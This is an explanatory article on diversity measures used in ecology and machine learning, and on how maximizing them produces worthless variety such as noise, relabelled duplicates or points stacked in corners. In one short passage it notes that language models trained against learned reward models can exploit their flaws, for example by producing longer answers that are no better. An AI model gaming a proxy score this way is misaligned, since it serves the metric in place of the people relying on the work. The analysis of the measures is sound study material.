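# How Maximizing a Measure of Diversity Can Produce Worthless Variety

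## What a diversity score measures, and what it means to maximize one

A diversity measure is a function that takes a collection of items, or a probability distribution over items, and returns a number for how varied it is. Ecologists use diversity measures to compare forests. Engineers use them to check whether an image generator draws more than one kind of dog, or whether a music service recommends more than one kind of song. Engineers also use them as part of an optimizer's goal, and the optimizer then searches for whatever scores highest. Sometimes the search returns the variety they wanted, but it can also return random noise, or one story told eight times with the hero's name changed, with a score just as high. A result like this is a degenerate optimum, meaning that it scores at or near the measure's maximum but lacks the variety people wanted the measure to capture.

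### Why objectives include a diversity term

An optimizer with a single score to maximize tends to repeat its one best output. Reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error, shows this plainly. The system finds itself in some situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward). Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The policy is the system's rule for picking: a probability for every available action in every state. A robot's actions are motor commands. For a language model, a program that generates text, one can treat a whole answer as a single action and ignore the states, so that the policy $\pi$ simply gives each answer $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, where $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$:

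$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x)$$

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) worked out which policy maximizes average reward. Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20. A policy that gives each a third of the probability earns 0.73 on average. Splitting evenly between the first two earns 0.995, and always producing the first earns 1.00. The optimal policy therefore never produces the second answer, though it is almost as good as the first. Korbak and colleagues stress that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that produces only its single best text.

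When several answers tie for the best, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training still won't keep them all likely. In their analysis, the push that training gives an outcome equals its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes with reward 1 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a third with reward 0 has probability 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 and both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.10 and the second a push of 0.06, so the first pulls further ahead only because it was already ahead. On a grid with four equally rewarding regions, a standard training algorithm put most of the probability on one of them, even with a term added to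 encourage exploration.

This outcome is usually called mode collapse, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines as a policy's concentration on a few high-reward responses at the expense of equally valid ones. It is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some language models give answers more varied than the texts they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. That result concerns training on example texts, but the same paper cites evidence of shrinking variety when developers train on a reward, for instance in summaries.

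One remedy is a diversity bonus, a term in the objective that rewards a higher diversity score. The policy then maximizes $J(\pi) + \alpha D(\pi)$, where $D$ is a diversity measure and $\alpha$ sets how much reward each unit of diversity adds. In the three-answer example, if $D$ is entropy in bits (defined just below) and $\alpha = 0.1$, always giving the first answer still scores 1.00, the even split between the two good answers scores 1.095, and the three-way split scores about 0.89. The bonus therefore makes using both good answers better than using only the first. With $\alpha = 1$, the three-way split scores highest of the three, at about 2.3, even though it gives the bad answer as often as each good one.

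### Entropy and effective number

Shannon entropy is the most common diversity measure in ecology, according to Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out which outcome occurred. Leinster (2020) proves in *Entropy and Diversity* that entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and that, over $n$ outcomes, it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, only when all of them are equally likely.

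Entropy in bits is an awkward measure of variety. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, although most people would call the second community twice as diverse. Jost therefore recommends converting entropy into an effective number, $2^H$ (or $e^H$ with natural logarithms), which is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. The two communities then score 8 and 16. Uneven communities score less than their species count, sometimes far less. Leinster gives the example of the great apes, which comprise eight species, with humans making up 99.99% of the individuals. If the other seven species shared the remainder equally, the effective number would be about 1.001.

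Both formulas depend only on the probabilities. A random pick among eight different songs has an entropy of 3 bits, and so does a random pick among eight files of static. Jost considers it a virtue that splitting every species into males and females, and counting each group as its own species, exactly doubles the effective number. This is harmless for a field biologist with settled species names, but an optimizer that can easily produce new labels can raise its score in the same way without adding anything a person would recognize as new. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists the failure to account for similarity between species as a shortcoming of the whole family of measures that includes the effective number.

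For images, maximizing pixel entropy produces static. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and drawing one uniformly at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for every pixel. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropies of independent tosses add up, so the total is 10,000 bits, the most that any distribution over these pictures can have. A typical draw is static, because almost none of these pictures have enough regularity to be compressed. Any fixed code, such as a compressed file format, has fewer than $2^{9{,}001}$ descriptions of 9,000 bits or less, so it can shorten fewer than one picture in $2^{999}$ by a tenth or more. A drawing of a face can be compressed because it has outlines and plain areas. A generator that chose evenly among a billion different good drawings would have an entropy of about 30 bits, compared with 10,000 for the static.

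Someone also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Herrmann and Schmidhuber observe in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when there are more possible objects than a system could ever encounter, an entropy-based score depends completely on some rule for grouping similar objects.

### Distance, similarity and embeddings

The alternative to counting labels is to compare the items themselves. A dispersion measure starts from the distance $d_{ij}$ between every two items in a collection of $n$. The two simplest are the average distance and the minimum distance:

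$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

For three points at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, the average distance between pairs is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.5. Average distance is a common diversity score for recommendations, generated images and candidate molecules, according to *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025).

Other diversity measures use a similarity measure $k(x, y)$, which rates how alike two items are, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Mathematicians call it a kernel if the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)$ is never negative for any items $x_i$ and any weights $c_i$, positive or negative. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, show how to compute an effective number from just a kernel and a sample, and they leave the choice of kernel to the user. Eight different blue shapes score 8 if the kernel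 compares only shape and 1 if it compares only color. The score doesn't measure the quality of the items, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure that does.

Shapes and colors are easy to compare, while songs, essays and photographs are not. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ by which a trained model represents a text or image $x$. Two lists of numbers have a distance, $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert$, and they also have a cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

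$$k(x,y) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert}$$

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1.41 and the cosine similarity is 0.96. Real embeddings often have hundreds of entries. The comparison leaves out any feature the model doesn't encode and gives too much weight to any feature the model overemphasizes.

### Comparing collections and building the best one

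A diversity measure can be used to compare existing collections or to guide an optimizer toward a new one. Mironov and Prokhorenkova separate these uses because each requires something different of the measure. For comparison, the measure has to rank any two collections sensibly. For optimization, it is enough that the collection with the highest score is varied. The minimum distance, which is the distance between the two closest items, works better for optimization than for comparison. A single duplicate reduces it to zero however varied the other items are, but maximizing it pushes the closest items apart.

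If maximizing a diversity measure produces a poor collection, the measure must rank that collection above some better one. People may never encounter this error when they use the measure for comparison, because they compare the collections they happen to have, and degenerate collections rarely occur until an optimizer builds them. Years of sensible rankings are therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to maximize.

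### The Goodhart effect

A diversity measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal when people optimize the proxy, and distinguishes four kinds. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

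*Regressional.* An editor scores a hundred batches of ten poems with an imperfect diversity measure and prints the top batch. That batch is probably varied, but its score probably also includes an error in its favor. If true variety and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, a batch that scores 4 points above average has on average only 2 points of extra true variety. Printing it was still the right choice, but that conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

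Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes a score beyond the range where it tracked the intended quality. Suppose that among holiday albums, those with higher pixel entropy show a wider range of scenes. An optimizer that can set pixels freely will maximize entropy by producing static, where nobody checked whether the relationship holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, explains more generally that typical outputs avoid this effect, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones.

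Stories about different things use different words, so vocabulary is a fair sign of variety among stories written without the score in mind. But a larger vocabulary doesn't cause variety, and replacing words with synonyms enlarges it while the stories stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favor length, and training produces longer answers that are no better.

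In an adversarial case, a music service pays extra for variety, judged by title and genre tag, so an uploader submits one track under forty titles. A similar case, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

For diversity scores, the extremal and adversarial kinds matter most. The editor in the first case only overrates a good batch, and someone who understands why vocabulary tracks variety can stop rewarding synonyms. A diversity bonus, by contrast, deliberately pushes the optimizer toward extreme scores. It also trains the system to pursue the score, which puts the system in the uploader's position. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the non-causal cobra effect: a regulator gives an agent an incentive to pursue the metric, and the agent's own search then causes the extremal effect, even without any intent to cheat. Korbak and colleagues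 point out that reward models are trained networks and so are vulnerable to inputs that fool them, and that language models optimized against them can exploit those inputs.

Diversity measures have four main kinds of degenerate optimum, and you can often tell from the measure which one to expect. Entropy over fine-grained outcomes such as pixels is highest for noise. Labels that are too fine lead to trivial variation. For example, a measure that counts distinct texts gives the maximum score to eight copies of a story that differ only in the hero's name. Average distance can lead to clusters at the extremes, because items at opposite edges of a space are the furthest apart, so a few clusters in the corners can score higher than an even spread. The fourth kind consists of items that are far apart only according to the measure, which can easily happen with embeddings. An optimizer may find pixels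 that place two photographs of one cat as far apart in the embedding as a cat and a truck, even though the photographs look identical to every viewer.

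## Sixteen points in a square: which arrangements score highest

Mironov and Prokhorenkova test common diversity measures on the small problem of spreading sixteen points out well in a square with sides of length 1. They use this problem because anyone can look at two arrangements and say which is more varied. Each point can represent an item such as a song, a picture or a molecule, and the distance between two points can represent how different the items are.

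### Average distance and largest distance

Sixteen points form 120 pairs. In a regular grid of four rows of four, the average distance over these pairs is 0.71. The highest average that any arrangement can reach is 0.91, and to reach it you stack four points on top of one another in each corner and leave the rest of the square empty. Each stack contains 6 pairs at distance 0, which makes 24. Each side of the square joins two stacks by 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, which makes 64 pairs at distance 1, and the two diagonals add 32 pairs at distance 1.414:

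$$\frac{24 \cdot 0 + 64 \cdot 1 + 32 \cdot 1.414}{120} = 0.91$$

Even two stacks of eight in opposite corners score 0.75, which is still more than the grid.

The corners score highest because of how distance changes as a point moves. If fifteen points stay fixed and the sixteenth slides along a straight line, the graph of its distance to any fixed point is convex, meaning that it may bend upward but never downward. The sum of fifteen convex graphs is also convex, and a convex graph is highest at one of its ends. An optimizer can therefore slide every point to the edge of the square, and then along the edge to a corner, without lowering the score. Landing on top of other points reduces the score too little to prevent this. The distances from a point in one of the four stacks to the other fifteen points add up to 13.66, compared with only 10.61 if that point moved to the empty center.

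The diameter, the largest distance between any two points, is a worse measure. Every arrangement with a point in each of two opposite corners scores the maximum of 1.41, so the grid ties with two stacks of eight. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also consider the sum of each point's distance to the point farthest from it. The two stacks of eight maximize that measure too.

### Minimum distance and energy

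Velikonivtsev, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs*, met the same problem while trying to build varied networks on which to test algorithms. When they maximized average distance for points on a line segment, the points piled up at the two ends. They proposed a measure called energy instead, after the energy of a set of equally charged particles that repel one another:

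$$-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, two points at distance 1 add 1 to the sum and two points at distance 0.01 add 100, so close pairs are heavily penalized. Raising $\gamma$ increases this penalty until only the closest pair matters and the measure ranks collections by minimum distance.

Four points on a line of length 1 show how the three measures differ. Average distance is highest with two points at each end (0.67, against 0.56 for an even spread). Minimum distance is highest with the points at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and energy with $\gamma = 1$ is highest with them at about 0, 0.32, 0.68 and 1.

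Energy, like the minimum distance, can misrank collections that nobody has optimized. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's pairs of arrangements, the clearly more varied one has two coinciding points in a corner, so its minimum distance is 0, while the other's is 0.11. Energy ranks the pair wrongly too, because a single duplicate sends it to minus infinity. Fifteen well-spread points plus one duplicate therefore tie with sixteen copies of a single point. The minimum distance can also mislead without duplicates. *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization* (2024) shows two sets that tie on it although every distance except those between nearest neighbors is larger in one of them.

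Mironov and Prokhorenkova accordingly advise against using energy to compare arbitrary datasets but call it safe as a target for optimization.

### The determinant

Recommender systems use a measure built from similarities instead of distances, and developers have also made it a training reward for language models. Picture each item as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows arranged so that the similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between them. The arrows span a slanted box, and the determinant of the table of similarities is the square of the box's volume. For two items with similarity $s$ it is $1 - s^2$, which is 1 when they have nothing in common and 0 when they are identical. For three items with similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$ it is

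$$1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

Mironov and Prokhorenkova take three items in which the first and second have similarity 0.2, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.7. The determinant is 0.278. If only the similarity between the first two increases, to 0.3, the determinant rises to 0.312.

The score rises because bringing the first two arrows closer together makes the third stick out further from their plane. The third arrow makes angles of about 53 and 46 degrees with the first two, which are 78 degrees apart. That separation is close to 99 degrees, at which all three would lie flat in one plane and the box would have no volume. As the first two arrows move closer together, the volume grows until their similarity reaches 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Beyond that, more similarity reduces the score.

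### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score uses the same table of similarities and turns it into an effective number. Friedman and Dieng define it in a few steps. Write the similarities of $n$ items as an $n \times n$ table with 1s on the diagonal and divide every entry by $n$. Then compute the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which describe how the arrows divide among $n$ perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so it is possible to treat them as probabilities and take the effective number:

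$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two items with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the items have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. At $s = 0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. Unlike the determinant, the score doesn't drop to zero when a collection contains a duplicate.

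The score can still fall when a point moves away from the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova put three points on a circle and measure the similarity of two points by the cosine of the angle between them. The second point is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is another 1.4 radians further on. If the third moves 0.1 radians further from both, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. If each point is treated as an arrow from the center of the circle, the arrows have only two perpendicular directions to fill, and the score is highest when they fill both equally. The third arrow already points slightly more than a right angle away from the middle of the first two. Turning it further makes it point more nearly opposite to them, which lowers the score because reversing an arrow does not change the eigenvalues.

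That explanation invites an objection, which is that cosines can be negative and a similarity measure without negative values might be safe. It isn't. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, put one point at distance 1 from each of two others and moved those two from 1.76 to 1.99 apart. Their similarity measure was a Gaussian kernel, which is always positive:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

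With the width $w$ set to 1, the Vendi Score fell from 2.294 to 2.288 and the determinant from 0.375 to 0.347.

Ban and colleagues then checked how often this happens with realistic data. They took embeddings of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and sorted them into batches of ten from one category. For each pair in a batch, they lengthened the distance between the two photographs as far as possible while keeping all other distances fixed. The determinant fell in 88% of the 225,000 trials and the Vendi Score in 34%. The Vendi Score's median drop was only 0.045%, and the score almost never fell when the lengthening was small. The lengthened distances may not correspond to any real photographs, so the test shows how the formulas behave near real data, not how often a practitioner would get a wrong answer. In a second test, they replaced one photograph with a copy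 of another from its batch. Average distance rose in 19% of those trials and the Vendi Score in 2%.

### Kernel width

The width $w$ in the Gaussian kernel determines how far apart two items have to be to count as two. With a width of 0.001, two points 0.01 apart have a similarity of $e^{-50}$, which is practically zero, and their Vendi Score is almost exactly 2. With a width of 1, the same points have a similarity of 0.99995 and a score of 1.0003.

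The width also determines how little variety an optimizer can produce and still score well. At a width of 0.001, sixteen points spaced 0.01 apart in one corner score 16, the maximum, even though they vary only trivially and leave the rest of the square empty. At a width of 1, the optimizer again stacks points in the corners, as the table shows for three arrangements.

| Measure | Two stacks of 8 in opposite corners | Four stacks of 4 in the corners | 4 × 4 grid |
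|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Largest distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Minimum distance | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Energy ($\gamma = 1$) | −∞ | −∞ | −1.69 |
| Determinant, width 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Vendi Score, width 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Vendi Score, width 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

When the kernel is wide compared with the square, similarity falls almost in proportion to the squared distance. The Vendi Score then depends mostly on the average squared distance between points, which is largest when the points are in the corners. The formula doesn't determine the right width. Ban and colleagues chose a width that gave two photographs at the typical distance between nearest neighbors a similarity of one half. Doubling that width raised the Vendi Score's failure rate in the lengthening test from 34% to 62%.

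The Vendi Score has a second setting, the order $q$, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* introduces to control how much rare items count. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2024) maximized the score for ten points in a square at several values of $q$. The points spread across the whole square, and higher values of $q$ pushed them toward its edge.

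### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova turned these failures into three requirements for a diversity measure that scores a fixed number of items by the distances between them. *Monotonicity* requires the score to rise whenever some distances grow and none shrink. *Uniqueness* requires it to rise when an item unlike any other in the collection replaces a duplicate. *Continuity* requires small changes in the distances to change the score only slightly.

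Without continuity, monotonicity and uniqueness don't prevent near-duplicates. A measure that counts distinct items and breaks ties by average distance satisfies both, but an optimizer maximizes it by placing four points almost on top of each other in each corner. This gives sixteen distinct points and an average distance of almost 0.91.

None of the fourteen existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfies all three axioms. Average distance fails uniqueness because moving a stacked point to the empty center lowers the score. The determinant, the Vendi Score, the largest distance and the minimum distance fail both monotonicity and uniqueness. Energy also fails both, but only in comparisons between two collections that each contain duplicates. Velikonivtsev and colleagues had said that energy satisfies weaker versions of both properties, which apply only when the original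 items are all distinct.

Whether these are the right axioms depends on what people want from variety. Uniqueness and continuity together imply that the score doesn't depend on which items are duplicated. Suppose a collection scored higher with an extra copy of $a$ than with an extra copy of $b$. Moving the extra $b$ slightly makes it a new item. By continuity, a small enough move leaves the score below the one with the extra $a$, but by uniqueness it must now be higher, which is a contradiction.

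As a result, a playlist with fifteen plays of one song and one of another has to score the same as a playlist with eight plays of each. If the two songs have nothing in common, the Vendi Score gives the first playlist 1.26 and the second 2. Mironov and Prokhorenkova find the tie intuitive because they use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and both playlists cover the same two songs. A listener may still find the first playlist less diverse.

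### Measures that satisfy the axioms

To show that the axioms are compatible, Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three. The simpler one, MultiDimVolume, finds the largest product of pairwise distances among subsets of each size from 2 to $n$, then adds up these products. Any subset of five or more points from the four corner stacks contains a duplicate, which makes its product zero, so the stacks score 1.41 + 1.41 + 2 = 4.83. The grid contains the same four corners and also has positive products for larger subsets, so it scores at least 5.39.

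The other measure, IntegralMaxClique, finds the largest group of items that are all at least $t$ apart, adds up the distances within that group, and accumulates the result over all values of $t$. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known method keeps the running time manageable as the collection grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Mironov and Prokhorenkova think such measures might still be usable for small collections, such as a hundred recommendations.

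A measure can satisfy the axioms and still be insensitive to something that matters. In MultiDimVolume, the term for all sixteen grid points is the product of 120 distances, most of them below 1, or about $6 \times 10^{-23}$. It is the only term that requires every point to be distinct, but it is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register when added to a total of more than 5. Mironov and Prokhorenkova mention a variant that avoids this problem by taking a root of each product, which gives a kind of average distance. The sixteen-point term is then 0.65. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) had similarly found that measures satisfying its own four axioms could still give counter-intuitive results.

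Mironov and Prokhorenkova left open whether any measure that satisfies their axioms is cheap to compute. For items that are points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, Ban and colleagues have since found one. Each point gets a smooth bump with a volume of 1, and the score is the volume under the combined outline of all the bumps. Overlapping parts count once, so a duplicate adds nothing, while points far apart add nearly 1 each. In up to three dimensions a computer can work out the score exactly and quickly. In higher dimensions, such as those of embeddings, Ban and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. For two points at distance $r$ the score is

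$$1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the bumps. Somebody still has to choose a width. Two points 0.01 apart score 1.98 with a width of 0.001 and 1.005 with a width of 1.

A bad choice of width does less damage here than with the Vendi Score, at least for points on a line. For such points, the score is 1 plus one such fraction for each gap between neighbors. Each fraction grows more slowly as its gap widens, so equal gaps give the highest total at any width. The margin can be small, though. With a width of 1, four evenly spaced points on a line of length 1 score 1.49, and two stacks at the ends score 1.45.

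For arbitrary tables of distances, such as ratings of how different two stories feel, the question remains open. Other recent proposals require less of a measure. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) proposes one with a property it calls monotonicity, which covers only the case where all distances grow by the same factor.

A measure that is quick to compute may still be hard to maximize. Emmerich, Pereverdieva and Deutz (2026) prove this for another similarity-based measure in *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard*, where the task is to pick the best few items from a fixed pool. They report that the same holds for average distance, minimum distance and energy. In practice, optimizers use shortcuts, such as adding whichever item raises the score most at each step, and these may miss the true maximum.

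### An even spread over a mostly worthless square

The usefulness of a perfectly even spread depends on the space over which it is even. For example, Velikonivtsev and colleagues consider a network of sixteen nodes in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is connected. Every possible network is then equally likely, so the distribution is as even as it can be. Yet nearly all of these networks look alike, with about 7.5 connections per node and the same degree of clustering. When the researchers instead maximized diversity directly, the kind of networks they got depended on how they measured the distance between two networks.

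The square has the same problem even when its distances are right. Suppose only 1% of it contains anything of value, such as songs that someone would play to the end or molecules that bind to a protein involved in a disease. An even spread of sixteen points puts 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 points there on average, so at least 84% of the time all sixteen are worthless. More features make this worse. If the valuable items fill a tenth of the range on each of ten features, they occupy one ten-billionth of the space. No axiom about distances can help, because a diversity measure that depends only on distances gives the same score wherever the valuable part lies.

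Nguyen and Dieng therefore multiply the Vendi Score by the average quality of the items, where $s(x)$ is the quality of item $x$. Suppose quality is 1 in the valuable part and 0 elsewhere, and the kernel is narrow enough that distinct points count as completely different. The even spread scores 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 on average. Sixteen copies of one valuable item score 1, and sixteen different valuable items score 16. When Nguyen and Dieng repeated their ten-point experiment with a quality function that peaked at the center of the square, the points moved inward but stayed apart.

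They report 70% to 170% more "effective discoveries" than rival methods, in tasks that included searches for drugs and new materials. These gains depend on a usable $s(x)$. In the searches for rare valuable items, $s(x)$ is a trained model's estimate of the probability that $x$ is one of them, based on the experiments so far. If the model wrongly gives the valuable 1% of the square a low probability, the search is unlikely to test anything there.

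## Dividing a community among similar species

The sixteen points could go anywhere in the square, but an ecologist who manages a forest usually starts from a fixed list of species and can change only their proportions. If she measures diversity by entropy, the most diverse community always has equal shares of each species, whether the species are ten grasses or ten plants from ten different families.

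### Raising entropy by relabelling

Take a wood in which half the trees are oaks and half are pines. Its entropy is 1 bit and its effective number is 2. A botanist now reclassifies the pines as ten local variants, each making up 5% of the wood. The entropy becomes

$$0.5\log_2 2 + 10 \times 0.05 \log_2 20 = 2.66 \text{ bits}$$

and the effective number rises to 6.3, although no tree has changed. With $k$ variants it would be $2\sqrt{k}$, so a hundred variants give 20 and there is no ceiling. Splitting every species by sex, as in Jost's example, affects all communities alike and leaves their ranking intact. Splitting only the pines favors woods with many pines.

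Maximizing the score does more damage. A manager who gives each of the eleven labels an equal share reports an effective number of 11, but her wood is now 10/11 pine. Under the old classification, its effective number has dropped from 2 to 1.36.

### A measure that includes similarity

In *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity*, Leinster and Cobbold (2012) add a second input to the species' shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$. It is a table $Z$ whose entry $Z_{ij}$ gives the similarity of species $i$ and $j$, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. From the two inputs they compute

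$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j$$

This is the average similarity between a member of species $i$ and an individual drawn at random from the community, and they call it the species' ordinariness. A community whose members are very ordinary on average has little diversity, so Leinster and Cobbold define diversity as 1 divided by the average ordinariness:

$$^qD^Z(p) = \Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

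The sum runs over the species that are present. The order $q$, which can be anything from 0 to infinity, sets the kind of average. At $q = 2$ the average is the plain weighted one, and the diversity is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two random individuals. The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but its limit there is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln (Zp)_i)$. If different species have nothing in common, this limit is the effective number from Shannon entropy. At infinite order, the diversity is 1 divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary species.

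Low orders give rare species more weight, so the choice of order can change which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Suppose the species have nothing in common, and compare a community with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to one with three equal species. At order 0 the first has 4 effective species and the second has 3, but at order 2 the first has only 1.9 and the second still has 3. Leinster and Cobbold found such a reversal in data from a Caribbean coral reef. Surveyors saw three fewer species there in 2005 than in 1996, yet at every order from 1 upward the reef was more diverse in 2005, by two to three effective species.

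In the relabelled wood, the ten pine variants might have similarity 1 to one another and 0 to the oaks. Each variant then has an ordinariness of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The oaks also have an ordinariness of 0.5, so the diversity is 2 at every order, as it was before the relabelling. If the variants instead have similarity 0.9 to one another, the order-1 diversity is 2.10.

A manager who maximizes this score gains little from the new names. At similarity 0.9, the best wood is 52% pine and scores 2.10. If $k$ equally common variants have similarity $s$ to one another, they count as $k/(1+(k-1)s)$ species. This count never exceeds $1/s$, so at 0.9 even a million variants count as at most 1.11 species. *(BT) Diversity from (LC) Diversity* (Meckes, 2025) reports a more general limit for similarities computed from distances by the formula $e^{-d}$, which is that the highest diversity attainable from a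 combined list of species never exceeds the sum of the highest diversities attainable from its parts.

Accounting for similarity can also reverse which of two real communities is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold used counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. With no similarity between species, the order-2 diversity is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the understorey. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus, *Memphis*, compared with 41% in the understorey. With a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the diversity falls to 2.43 in the canopy and 2.84 in the understorey.

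### One best distribution for every order

Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that for any symmetric $Z$ with no negative entries and a positive diagonal, some distribution maximizes the diversity of every order $q$ at once, even though changing $q$ can reverse a ranking. The maximum value is also the same for every order.

Leinster and Meckes begin their proof with a distribution that maximizes diversity at some order between 0 and 1. If two species present differed in ordinariness, moving a little abundance from the most ordinary species to the least ordinary one would raise the diversity, which is impossible. All the species present must therefore have the same ordinariness, $K$. Every kind of average of equal numbers is that same number, so the diversity is $1/K$ at all orders.

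The second step uses the fact that a community's diversity never rises as $q$ increases. Suppose a distribution maximizes diversity at one order, with diversity $1/K$. At a higher order its diversity is still $1/K$, while every other distribution has at most the diversity it had at the lower order, which was no more than $1/K$. The same distribution therefore maximizes diversity at the higher order too. Repeating the argument from starting orders closer and closer to 0 covers the whole range.

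In one of Leinster and Meckes's examples, a pond has a newt and two species of frog. The frogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. Someone who ignored similarity would give each species a third of the community, and someone who treated the frogs as one species would give the newt a half and each frog a quarter. The shares that maximize diversity fall in between, at 0.478 for the newt and 0.261 for each frog.

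The theorem requires a symmetric $Z$ and complete freedom to choose the proportions. For example, if a manager can choose only between a community with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and one with three equal shares, neither is best at every order. Leinster and Meckes leave open what happens when someone can change an existing community only slightly, which is closer to most conservation work.

### The species in the middle

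Equal ordinariness applies only to the species that are present, so the best distribution can leave some out. Suppose three species have these similarities:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0.3 & 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second species resembles both of the others, which have little in common. Let it have a share $m$, and let the two outer species split the rest equally. Two random individuals then have an expected similarity of

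$$0.65 + 0.3m + 0.05m^2$$

and the order-2 diversity is 1 divided by this. Every increase in $m$ lowers the score. Three equal shares score 1.32, and two halves with nothing in the middle score 1/0.65 = 1.54. By the theorem, 1.54 is then the maximum at every order. The outer species have an ordinariness of 0.65 in this community, and the absent species would have 0.8, so any individual of it would be more ordinary than those already there.

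To find such a maximum for a longer list of species, Leinster and Meckes try every subset. For each one, they solve linear equations for the shares that make its members equally ordinary. They discard any solution with a negative share and keep the subset with the highest diversity. In this example, solving the equations for all three species gives the middle one a share of minus 3. The number of subsets doubles with each added species, but a laptop took only a few seconds for a list of 25.

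The middle species keeps a place if its similarity to its neighbors is below 0.65. At 0.6, its best share is 11%.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

Ecologists had met vanishing species earlier, in a measure that the statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1982. Rao's quadratic entropy is the expected dissimilarity $d_{ij}$ of two individuals drawn at random:

$$Q = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

$Q$ is the average pairwise distance, with pairs of species weighted by their shares of the community. Maximizing the same measure for sixteen points in the square stacked them in its corners. If $d_{ij} = 1 - Z_{ij}$, the order-2 diversity is $1/(1-Q)$, so the same distribution maximizes both $Q$ and the diversity.

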